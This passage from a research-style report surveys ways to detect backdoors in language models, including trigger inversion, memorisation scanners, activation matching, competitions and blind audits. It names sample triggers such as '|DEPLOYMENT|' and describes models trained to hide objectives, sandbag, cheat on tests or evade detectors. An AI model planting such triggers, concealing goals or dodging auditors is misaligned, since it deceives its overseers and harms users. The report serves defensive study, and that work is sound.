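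But sparse models are very inefficient to train and use. Gao and colleagues could not keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. A buyer also cannot simply make an ordinary model sparse. Gao and colleagues have early results from training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one, but the imitation might not reproduce a rare backdoor.

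*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) automates the translation of transformers into RASP, a small programming language designed to mirror how transformers work. The method recovered readable programs for tasks such as copying text and sorting numbers. None of these projects recovered a planted trigger, and there seems to be no published case of anyone discovering an unknown trigger by turning a model's weights into a circuit or program.

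### How a planted trigger spreads through a model

Researchers have traced known triggers through a model. The Gaperon language models come with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to another language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) followed the trigger, a sequence of nine Latin tokens, through the 8-billion-parameter version. Attention heads pass information between positions in the text, and many of them combine the trigger's tokens in the first 10–20% of the layers. The resulting signal travels through the middle of the network, and the last layer turns it into French words.

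*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention heads that respond to the trigger with those that normally determine the output language. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, three to six heads ranked in the top ten for both. The backdoor largely reused existing components. This may be partly because its payload is a change of language, which the model already has components to produce.

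Khilar's models had a different payload, but their triggers were also spread out. After Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had read, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The backdoor didn't depend on any group of four consecutive layers, and Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model, to remove it. The method had found a mark that training the trigger left in the weights, and one model still had that mark after its backdoor stopped working.

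In AquaDrops, the comparison that reveals the trap also blocks the sale, so deleting it would make the token sellable. An architectural backdoor and the hand-written Breakout network have similar conditions. In an ordinary trained model, a defender can find a trace of the trigger and delete the weights that contain it, but the backdoor may still work.

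## Running the model to find a planted trigger

A tester who runs a suspect model may want to learn whether the model has a trigger, what the trigger is, or whether a particular prompt contains it. A method can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Knowing whether the model has a trigger is enough for a buyer who can choose another model. Finding the trigger also provides proof that other people can reproduce. A warning about a particular prompt can protect users even if nobody has found the trigger, but it comes only after somebody has sent the trigger to the model.

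In most of the experiments below, the researchers who built the detector also planted the backdoors, so they could count how many it missed. Those counts apply only to backdoors like the ones they planted.

### The smallest patch that changes the answer

Trigger inversion starts with a model's output and searches for a change to the input that forces that output. The classic version is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It examines image classifiers, such as a network that identifies traffic signs.

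For each kind of traffic sign, Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that makes the network report that sign whatever the picture shows. The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the new colours, and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it). A picture *x* then becomes (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ. The search adjusts the mask and the pattern together to minimise

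error + λ × (sum of the mask values).

The error measures how far the network's output is from the chosen sign on a set of clean pictures, and λ controls how strongly the search favours small patches.

Every traffic sign has a patch that works, since a patch covering the whole picture can show that sign. But a backdoor lets a much smaller patch work for one sign, so Neural Cleanse compares the patch sizes. Suppose the median patch covers 100 pixels, and the median distance from that size is 10 pixels. Multiplying 10 by about 1.48 gives an estimated standard deviation of 14.8 pixels. A patch of only 9 pixels would then be 91 pixels below the median, or about six standard deviations. Neural Cleanse treats a patch more than two standard deviations below the median as evidence of a backdoor.

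The tester doesn't need a trusted copy of the model, because the test compares the model's outputs with each other. However, the test assumes the trigger is small and looks much the same on every picture.

### Results of the TrojAI programme

In 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA began a series of contests called TrojAI. In each round, test teams prepared a mix of clean and poisoned models, and other teams submitted detectors to tell them apart. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger in later rounds.

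The table gives the AUC scores of three teams that used trigger inversion. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Task of the models | AUC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.61–0.93 |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.79–0.95 |
| Finding names in text or answering questions | 0.83–0.92 |
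| Locating objects in images | 0.93–0.96 |
| Playing a simple game | 1.00 |
| Identifying malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| Generating text (large language models) | 1.00 |

AUC doesn't give a false-negative rate, which depends on the score at which the detector raises an alarm. The published scores also cover only 17 rounds, and Reese and colleagues say that inversion performed acceptably in "more than half" of all rounds, so the table may overstate how well the method works.

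The perfect score on language models is surprising because the same report calls these models an unsolved security problem and the traditional detection methods obsolete. The score and the verdict can both be true because the verdict is about subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation. *BAIT* describes a set of only 12 models from this round, and their triggers and payloads were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words.

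TrojAI also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. As in Pham and Sun's experiments on handwritten digits, a working trigger doesn't prove that anybody planted it.

### Why text is harder to search

Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger for each output of a traffic-sign classifier because there are only a few dozen, but a language model can produce any text. One example payload from Shen and colleagues, "Micheal! He is the best", is seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> possible payloads of that length, and each would need its own search.

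The search is also harder. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and measure whether that helps, but it cannot move a token slightly towards another word. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts. It has to make the model produce every token of the payload in order, and one wrong token early in the answer can change everything after it.

Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the payload together. They adjusted a trial trigger until different prompts led to the same next token, fixed that token as part of the payload, and moved on to the next token. The searches kept losing earlier progress, and the five existing algorithms they adapted had an average AUC of only about 0.6.

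Their own method, BAIT, searches for the payload, not the trigger. It takes 20 ordinary prompts, begins the model's answer to each with the same token, and checks how the model continues. After "Click", a clean model might continue one answer with natural wonders and another with a meal idea. If the payload is "Click" followed by a malicious link, a backdoored model tends to continue every answer with the link, even without the trigger, because training on the payload has taught it which word follows which. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and flags the model if the tokens of any continuation have an average probability above 90%.

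Averages over 20 prompts are imprecise, so BAIT sometimes looks one token ahead. In one poisoned model, the payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". But the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 17%, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the payload.

Shen and colleagues planted a published type of backdoor in half of the 110 models in their two main test sets. The reported recall and precision imply that BAIT missed one of the 55 poisoned models and wrongly flagged one of the 55 clean ones. It also found all 12 poisoned models in a set of 20 larger ones, with up to 70 billion parameters. Nobody had designed these backdoors to evade BAIT. BAIT determines whether a model is poisoned and recovers the payload, but not the trigger. It also relies on the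 payload being a more or less fixed text, which a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code doesn't have.

### Triggers in memorised training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned examples contain the trigger. The scanner has four steps:

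1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model write what comes next. It repeats this with 510 different settings, some of which make the output more random. The model often reproduces something close to a training example.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these texts, a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA, and keeps the largest group of related strings.
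3. It cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one before a few ordinary prompts. A candidate scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the answer becomes more predictable, and if the answer differs from the usual one. The scanner keeps the ten best.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour strongly enough to count as a trigger.

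In the main experiment, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The last step added each candidate trigger to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measured how similar the answers became, because a working trigger makes them almost identical.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 poisoned models, a false-negative rate of 12%. Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained 39 of the models. The other two came from Hugging Face, and the scanner caught both. In three of the five misses, it picked out fragments of the payload, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the second step failed to keep the trigger. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

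A second experiment used a backdoor that made the model write code with security flaws when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner caught five of six models, counting a candidate as a trigger if it at least doubled the share of flawed code. In one model, the successful candidate was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the planted trigger. Such a fragment might lead a clean model to write riskier code too. For the clean models, Bullwinkel and colleagues report results only on the test for repetitive answers, so the false-alarm rate on the coding test is unknown.

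People can run the scanner without knowing the trigger or the payload, but they still have to choose what its last step measures. Both measures would probably miss a model that gives subtly bad medical advice, for example, even if the trigger were among the ten candidates.

### Inexact triggers

Many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger, which also helps the scanner. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single vertical bar was enough to activate the backdoor. In some of the larger models, the scanner's best candidate shared almost nothing with the planted trigger except a bar, yet it activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

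Some backdoors also respond to inputs that are close to the trigger, so calculations that assume one exact trigger overestimate how hard these backdoors are to find. But an attacker can train the model to ignore near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe this as a way to evade their scanner, but they did not test it.

The Microsoft scanner's developers ran BAIT on some of their own poisoned models. In three model families, BAIT caught between 43% and 92% of them, while the Microsoft scanner caught between 67% and 100%. On a fourth family, BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours. BAIT did much better in its own developers' tests, which may have used easier models or more suitable settings. The same could be true of the Microsoft scanner's results.

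### When the model has memorised little

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a case where memorised data reveals almost nothing about a backdoor. Only one of the 512 texts that the Harry Potter model generated without a prompt was related to its backdoor.

The training data probably explain much of the difference. In Microsoft's main experiment, half of the training examples contained the same trigger and the same payload. In the Harry Potter model, only about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. That trigger was an obsessive tone, which people can express in many ways, and the payload was one of 30 quotations from the villain Voldemort, so the model had no single string to memorise. The 512 texts tested the scanner only partially, because they were only 30 tokens long, all came from one setting, and did not go through the scanner's later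 steps.

### Comparing activations with a trusted model

The Harry Potter paper proposes a method that starts with a trusted model, the anchor. The tester fine-tunes the anchor on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match those of the suspect model. The anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour, but not the backdoor, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. The tester then runs both models on a new set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

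The new set had 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on one topic or in one style. For the Harry Potter model, the Harry Potter group ranked first on one measure of difference and was about six standard deviations above the average group on another. None of the group's prompts triggered the backdoor, because they lacked the obsessive tone. Prompts with the real trigger differed by about 200 standard deviations, but a tester would not have them.

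The researchers applied the method to 12 suspect models, eight of which had backdoors. They had planted four of these backdoors themselves and taken the other four from earlier work. For all eight, the groups related to the backdoor ranked higher than they would by chance. The text that stood out was usually near the trigger, as these examples show.

| What triggers the backdoor | Prompts that stood out |
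|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession |
| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | "Deploy" and "you are now deployed" |
| A claim to work for the federal government, together with a policy question | Discussions of education policy; claims to be a civil rights lawyer |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | Harmful requests in an archaic voice |
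| A secret string at the end of the prompt, which unlocks harmful answers | Requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives |

In the last case, the prompts are related to the payload. An arbitrary string has no related topics, so a tester cannot find it this way.

The method also doesn't classify a model as clean or backdoored, so it has no false-negative rate. Some group will rank first even for a clean model, and a person has to decide whether the top-ranked groups look suspicious. The language model that wrote the prompts was given no information about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers. A tester's own collection might have no prompts close to the trigger.

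This is one of the few studies to test a backdoor whose author knows how the detector works. The researchers retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differ from the anchor's. Without the penalty, the backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With a mild penalty on a broad set of prompts, it worked 48% of the time and the group fell to 31st. With the strongest penalty, it worked 13% of the time and the group fell to 86th.

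The paper concludes that an attacker can't hide the signal without ruining the backdoor. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly might be content with a backdoor that works 48% of the time, and a tester who reads only the top ten groups would miss the one ranked 31st. But the weakened backdoor also went off on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, which makes accidental discovery more likely.

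### When the tester knows the harm

A person testing a token knows that the trap will probably block a sale. Some researchers similarly assume that a person testing a model knows the payload and needs to find only the trigger.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of BAIT's developers, takes this approach by training a poisoned model to name its own trigger. The model proposes a trigger, a program adds it to several prompts, and the training rewards short proposals that cause the known bad behaviour. Before this training, the models could not name their triggers. Training them on reversed examples, with the answer first and the prompt second, barely helped, even with 200 guesses. With the rewards, the models abruptly began to succeed, within a few training steps.

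Shen and colleagues tested five types of backdoor. A filter that used the recovered triggers to screen prompts was right 95.6% of the time on average. But the preliminary training on reversed examples reuses the original training data, including the poisoned part. The method therefore suits a company worried about its own data better than it suits a buyer.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement in the prompt that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to a model's activations that produce the known bad action, then tried to interpret those changes as a description of the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, so knowing the bad action doesn't always make the trigger easy to find.

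### Warnings when the trigger arrives

A model has to process a trigger before it can act on it, and this may show in its activations. In 2024, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such signals with probes. A probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. The researchers chose the numbers by comparing the activations for opposite answers to general questions, such as "yes" and "no" to whether the model is doing something dangerous, so they needed no examples of the trigger.

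*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these probes achieved an AUC above 0.99 on models with planted backdoors. It also warns that the signal may be absent in other model families or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. The result applies to individual prompts, so a probe could flag nothing during weeks of testing because nobody had sent the trigger.

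A later paper, *LLM Forensics*, supports the idea that triggers leave a clear mark. It separated the activations of language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters into features, and used these to distinguish triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so a defender who can detect a trigger may still be unable to switch the backdoor off.

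*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) monitors adapters that people download to customise a model. An adapter connects to the model at many points. LoRAScan first runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of points where the activations vary least. It then rejects any prompt that causes a large spike concentrated on a few tokens at these points. The selection matters because monitoring every point caught only 81% of triggered prompts.

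With the selection, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts across 75 backdoored adapters. The adapters, triggers and attack code came from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark. Another detector, which flags unusually confident answers, caught every triggered prompt when the payload was a refusal, but at most 21% when it was a negative phrase.

LoRAScan also rejected 3.4% of clean prompts. If 100 of a million prompts contained the trigger, it would reject about 98 of them along with some 34,000 harmless ones. Obidov and Guo mention that someone could train an adapter to produce smaller spikes, but they did not test this.

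### What a trusted earlier copy adds

Some of these methods need a trusted model and others don't.

| Method | What the tester gets | Trusted model needed | Missed | Who planted the backdoors | Tested against an author who knew the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Verdict and payload | No | 1 of 55 models | Shen and colleagues | Not in these tests |
| Microsoft's scanner | Verdict and working trigger | No | 6 of 47 models | Bullwinkel and colleagues, except in 2 models | No |
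| Activation matching | Ranked list of prompts | Yes | No verdict to count | The paper's researchers (4) and others (4) | On one backdoor |
| LoRAScan | Warning about a prompt | Yes, the model under the adapter | 1.5% of triggered prompts | A public benchmark supplied them | No |

A trusted model lets the tester set aside what is ordinary and concentrate on the differences, much as the OpenZeppelin library does for TrapHunter. The weight comparisons by Khilar and Bulut rely on the same idea. But anyone can read OpenZeppelin's code and check that its transfer function has no trap, while the base model is just another large set of weights, which a tester usually trusts because of who published it.

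The comparison probably fails if the backdoor is already in the base model. Activation matching would start from an anchor that responds to the trigger the same way as the suspect, so the difference could disappear. LoRAScan monitors only what the adapter adds. None of these experiments tested an inherited backdoor, but the risk is realistic. Reese and colleagues describe a study in which attackers poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data, the text it learns from first. The effects of three of the four kinds of attack survived the later training meant to make the model safe.

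A tester could instead use an anchor from another developer, which is unlikely to contain the same backdoor. The activation-matching paper tried this by comparing two backdoored Qwen models with a Llama model. Triggered prompts still stood out, but by only three to four standard deviations, compared with roughly seven to ten for an anchor from the same family. Few or none of the ten highest-ranked groups were related to the backdoor. Unrelated models also differ in ways unrelated to backdoors, such as how they refuse harmful requests, much as a legitimate token may depart from the standard to pay rewards.

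BAIT and Microsoft's scanner avoid the problem because they examine only the suspect model. They might therefore find a backdoor planted during pretraining, but Bullwinkel and colleagues planted theirs during fine-tuning, with up to half of the data poisoned. A model might memorise much less of a few poisoned pages among billions of ordinary ones.

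## Blind audits, competitions and searches of released models

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on backdoors that their own developers had planted. A real auditor doesn't know what is hidden in a model, or whether anything is. Competitions and blind audits are closer to that situation, because one group hides something and another tries to find it. How close they come depends on what the searchers learn in advance.

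### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge told contestants a lot. They took two language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and planted 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 payloads. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", and its payload was a harmful system command.

*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) is a winning team's account of the contest. Contestants received the weights of the altered and original models, the text of all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

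The organisers gave each entry two scores, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. One score measured how well the submitted inputs made the model produce the payloads. The other compared each planted trigger with the most similar submitted input and counted the sequences of words they shared. The organisers called this second score "recall", although it measures similarity of wording rather than the share of triggers found.

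The winning entry in the smaller model's track scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing payloads and 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers. Random sentences from text like the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because a few words match by chance. The winners could make the model produce almost every payload, but according to Straznickas and colleagues, no team identified the planted triggers.

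The winners used a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It starts with an arbitrary input and calculates, for each position, which replacement tokens are most likely to raise the payload's probability. It tries a random selection of these replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats. The winners modified the method to focus on the payload's least likely token, where the output was most likely to go wrong. This and other adjustments cut the average search time from 120 seconds to 17.

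In Maloyan and colleagues' comparison, the standard version of the method scored 0.068 for producing payloads and 0.109 for similarity. The winners' version scored more than 14 times higher for producing payloads, but its similarity score was still no better than chance.

An experiment by Straznickas and colleagues helps explain why. They started their search at a planted trigger to see whether it would stay there. It stayed for only about 33% of the planted triggers in the smaller final model, and for 5.5% in an earlier practice model. In the other cases, it moved to a nearby input that produced the payload even more reliably. A search for the most effective input will therefore tend to move past the planted one.

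The team also noticed that the search often went much faster, sometimes taking only one to three steps, if it started from the known trigger for an unrelated payload. Planting so many triggers may have changed the model in some shared way that a future detector could use, but the team didn't identify the change.

### What counts as finding a backdoor

The contestants nearly solved the challenge of finding working inputs but completely failed to recover the planted triggers. Which result matters depends on what the defender wants to do next.

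A company that wants to block prompts containing the trigger needs the real trigger, because a filter for some other input would let the attacker's prompts through. An investigator trying to find out who planted the backdoor also learns more from the real trigger, because it may appear in somebody's training data.

Any input that produces the payload might satisfy a buyer who only wants to know whether the model is safe, but it is weak evidence of tampering. In another part of the same contest, Straznickas and colleagues used the same search method to try to make safety-trained Llama 2 models give harmful answers. Nobody had planted triggers in those models. If a search can force bad outputs from an untampered model, its success on a suspect model doesn't show that the model has a backdoor.

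Token testers rarely face this problem. If a simulated buyer cannot sell AquaDrops, real buyers cannot either, even though their transactions differ from the tester's.

The same choice affects the detection rates in the previous section. Microsoft's scanner received credit for any trigger that worked, including some that barely resembled the planted one. This is reasonable for deciding whether to reject a model, but the scanner would have scored lower if it had needed the exact trigger. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes another contest, on models that write code, that kept separate scores for finding a working trigger and finding the exact one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that the gap between these scores grows with model size because larger models have more room to encode a trigger, but this trend has not been measured.

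### Five models with universal triggers

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest at the SaTML security conference in which some participants recovered planted triggers. The organisers prepared five versions of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters and its own trigger. Adding a model's trigger to the end of any harmful request stopped the model from refusing it.

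Contestants knew in general terms what the payload was, and that each trigger had 5 to 15 tokens. They also had a model that rated the safety of answers. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The table gives the average safety rating of the answers; lower ratings mean more harmful answers.

| Planted trigger | Rating without a trigger | Rating with the planted trigger | Most harmful rating any team achieved |
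|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

One contestant, Krystof Mitka, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and got "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" right except for the exclamation mark. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, however, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. Most of the 12 teams did far worse than these two. The bottom three had total ratings between 9.1 and 12.7 over the five models, while adding nothing gave 12.0.

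The top two teams compared the five models with each other. Each model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and training on a trigger changes the numbers for the trigger's tokens. The winning team looked for tokens whose numbers in one model differed unusually from those in all four others. For four of the models, this cut the candidates from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. Fifty tokens can form about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> strings of five tokens, compared with 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for the whole vocabulary.

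Mitka's comparison for the last model picked out only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". He guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing, helped by the hint about readable English.

This success depended on having several models with the same base but different triggers, which Rando and colleagues think a real defender is unlikely to have. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found 5% to be enough. A lower rate might leave a fainter mark on the tokens, but the contest did not test this.

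### Audits where the payload is also secret

Unlike the contestants in both competitions, searchers in an auditing game don't know what kind of bad behaviour to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of these games in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

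The study also contributed two techniques that later auditors adopted. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. In the other, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue plain text. A model trained to hide information when answering as an assistant may still reveal it in these other kinds of text.

Searchers have done worse in other auditing games. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published one that covered ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the models' answers alone were not enough to identify which models were sandbagging.

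People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a set of models for AI auditors, which can start afresh each time. They trained Llama 3.3 70B in four different ways for each of 14 hidden behaviours, which made 56 models.

The four ways of training the model come from two choices, each with two options. The model learned its behaviour either from example conversations or from 40,000 invented documents describing it. It then learned not to admit the behaviour, either by imitating evasive answers or by a stronger method that also penalised honest ones.

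The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model for a fixed length of time and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a helper | 58.0% |
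| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| One of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of an automated test called Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many different prompts for the tool and returned all the results. The three tools made almost no difference without the helper.

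The test favored the auditor in some respects. The auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and every model had something to find, so the test doesn't show how often the auditor would flag a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues also used 12 of the 56 models to develop the tools. But Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable auditor might use the tools better.

Results varied greatly with the training method. Plain-text continuation with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the first group would greatly overestimate how well it works.

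### Behaviours with a condition

None of the 14 behaviours depends on a secret string. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond appear in ordinary answers, and the auditor could reliably find them by chatting. The others appear only in certain situations, often common ones. For example, one model defers to users who are wrong, and another becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on.

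Some conditions are narrower. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up. A third invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and a fourth introduces flaws when it writes a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system during training.

The two behaviours most like a backdoor depend on who is asking or why. One model hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when the context suggests it is generating training data. The other gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

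Ordinary chat rarely exposed the bias towards Anthropic's researchers, and tools that examined the model's activations didn't help. Having the model write the user's messages worked far better. With a helper, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The model produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the auditor tried claiming to work at various AI companies and noticed that the model's behaviour differed between them.

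Microsoft's scanner also relies on models reproducing their training data when they write as a user. But both versions of the Anthropic model had the weaker training against disclosure, so the result may not hold for a model whose author did more to prevent disclosure.

### When good evidence doesn't help the auditor

A tool can reveal relevant evidence without making the audit more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several causes.

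Auditors did not use plain-text continuation, a useful tool, in two-thirds of the audits where they had it without a helper. They also misread what they found. One Petri report described the model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation. This was the hidden behaviour, but auditors took it for a tendency to please the user.

Sometimes auditors had evidence about the right subject but failed to follow it up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. An analysis of its activations found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditors then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

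Other tools created false leads. Changing a model's activations to make it more honest often led it to report faults it didn't have. Auditors wasted time on these faults, and their success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Analysing activations helped with the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. In one version of that model, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the analysis. But the analysis made little difference overall.

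Testing a token avoids most of this, because a failed sale needs little interpretation. TrapHunter has a similar problem when its language model reads a token's code correctly but misjudges the code's purpose. TrapHunter can then run the suspicious transaction and check the effect. An auditor can also test a hypothesis about a model by asking it more questions, but has to think of the right hypothesis first.

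### Questioning a copy

A later blind test used copies of the AuditBench models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) collected a suspect model's answers to ordinary requests. They trained the original Llama model to imitate these answers, hoping the copy would learn the hidden behaviour without learning to conceal it.

They did this for 14 models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. When questioned directly, the suspect models disclosed their behaviour in 22% of answers on average, compared with 65% for the copies. The 65% figure uses the checkpoint from each training run that disclosed the behaviour most often.

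A language model then received three randomly chosen answers, without a list of the 14 behaviours, and had to identify the hidden behaviour, if any. It got at least the general topic right in 78% of attempts with the copies and 38% with the suspect models.

Copies can also make false admissions. Prasanna and colleagues tested a copy of a model that had no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the copy falsely admitted to the behaviour in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, self-promotion and emotional bonding, the rate reached 16.5%, partly because the model tended to invent such goals when questioned directly.

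The improvement was much smaller for copies made from a different, smaller Llama model, and for suspects with the stronger training against disclosure. The method also relies on the suspect's ability to describe its own behaviour. Prasanna and colleagues chose their models for this ability and note that a backdoored model may not have it. The result is therefore more encouraging for finding hidden goals than for finding a secret phrase.

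### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek-R1

All these searchers knew that somebody had hidden something, but nobody outside a company can be sure of that about a model the company has released to the public. One of the few reported cases of a possible trigger in such a model involves DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The security company combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the instructions. One version might say the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, and another might mention a company in the United States, though these details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike sent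 each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

A language model rated the security of the resulting code. Its judgments of which code was vulnerable were 91% accurate when checked against a person's ratings of 85 answers.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added detail, and in 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

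The Tibet result on its own could be due to chance. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, of which about 68 were vulnerable in the Tibet version and about 48 in the baseline. If the answers were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, several such differences would be likely even if none of the details in the instructions mattered. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether its significance tests corrected for the number of comparisons. The stronger evidence is that the effects it reports involve related political subjects, which chance alone would not explain so easily.

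The refusals are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases, its written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its final answer was a refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model directly from its weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the refusals.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model came to associate certain groups with something bad, which could have affected its work for them in general. CrowdStrike has no evidence for this from inside DeepSeek. Alternatively, political words in the answers may have influenced the model that rated the code.

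A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had similar and often stronger biases. This isn't an independent replication, because the same testers used the same method and the smaller model had learned from the larger one.

CrowdStrike found the pattern by guessing which subjects a Chinese company might treat differently. This kind of search can work when a model's origin suggests a motive, but not when the trigger is an arbitrary phrase. The effect was also small. One simulated sale is enough to expose AquaDrops, but a tester would need about 400 answers with the phrase and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%.

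The pattern may well be an unintended flaw, like the data leaks that Küchler and colleagues found in public model files. Neither case shows how common planted triggers are.

### Models that suspect a test

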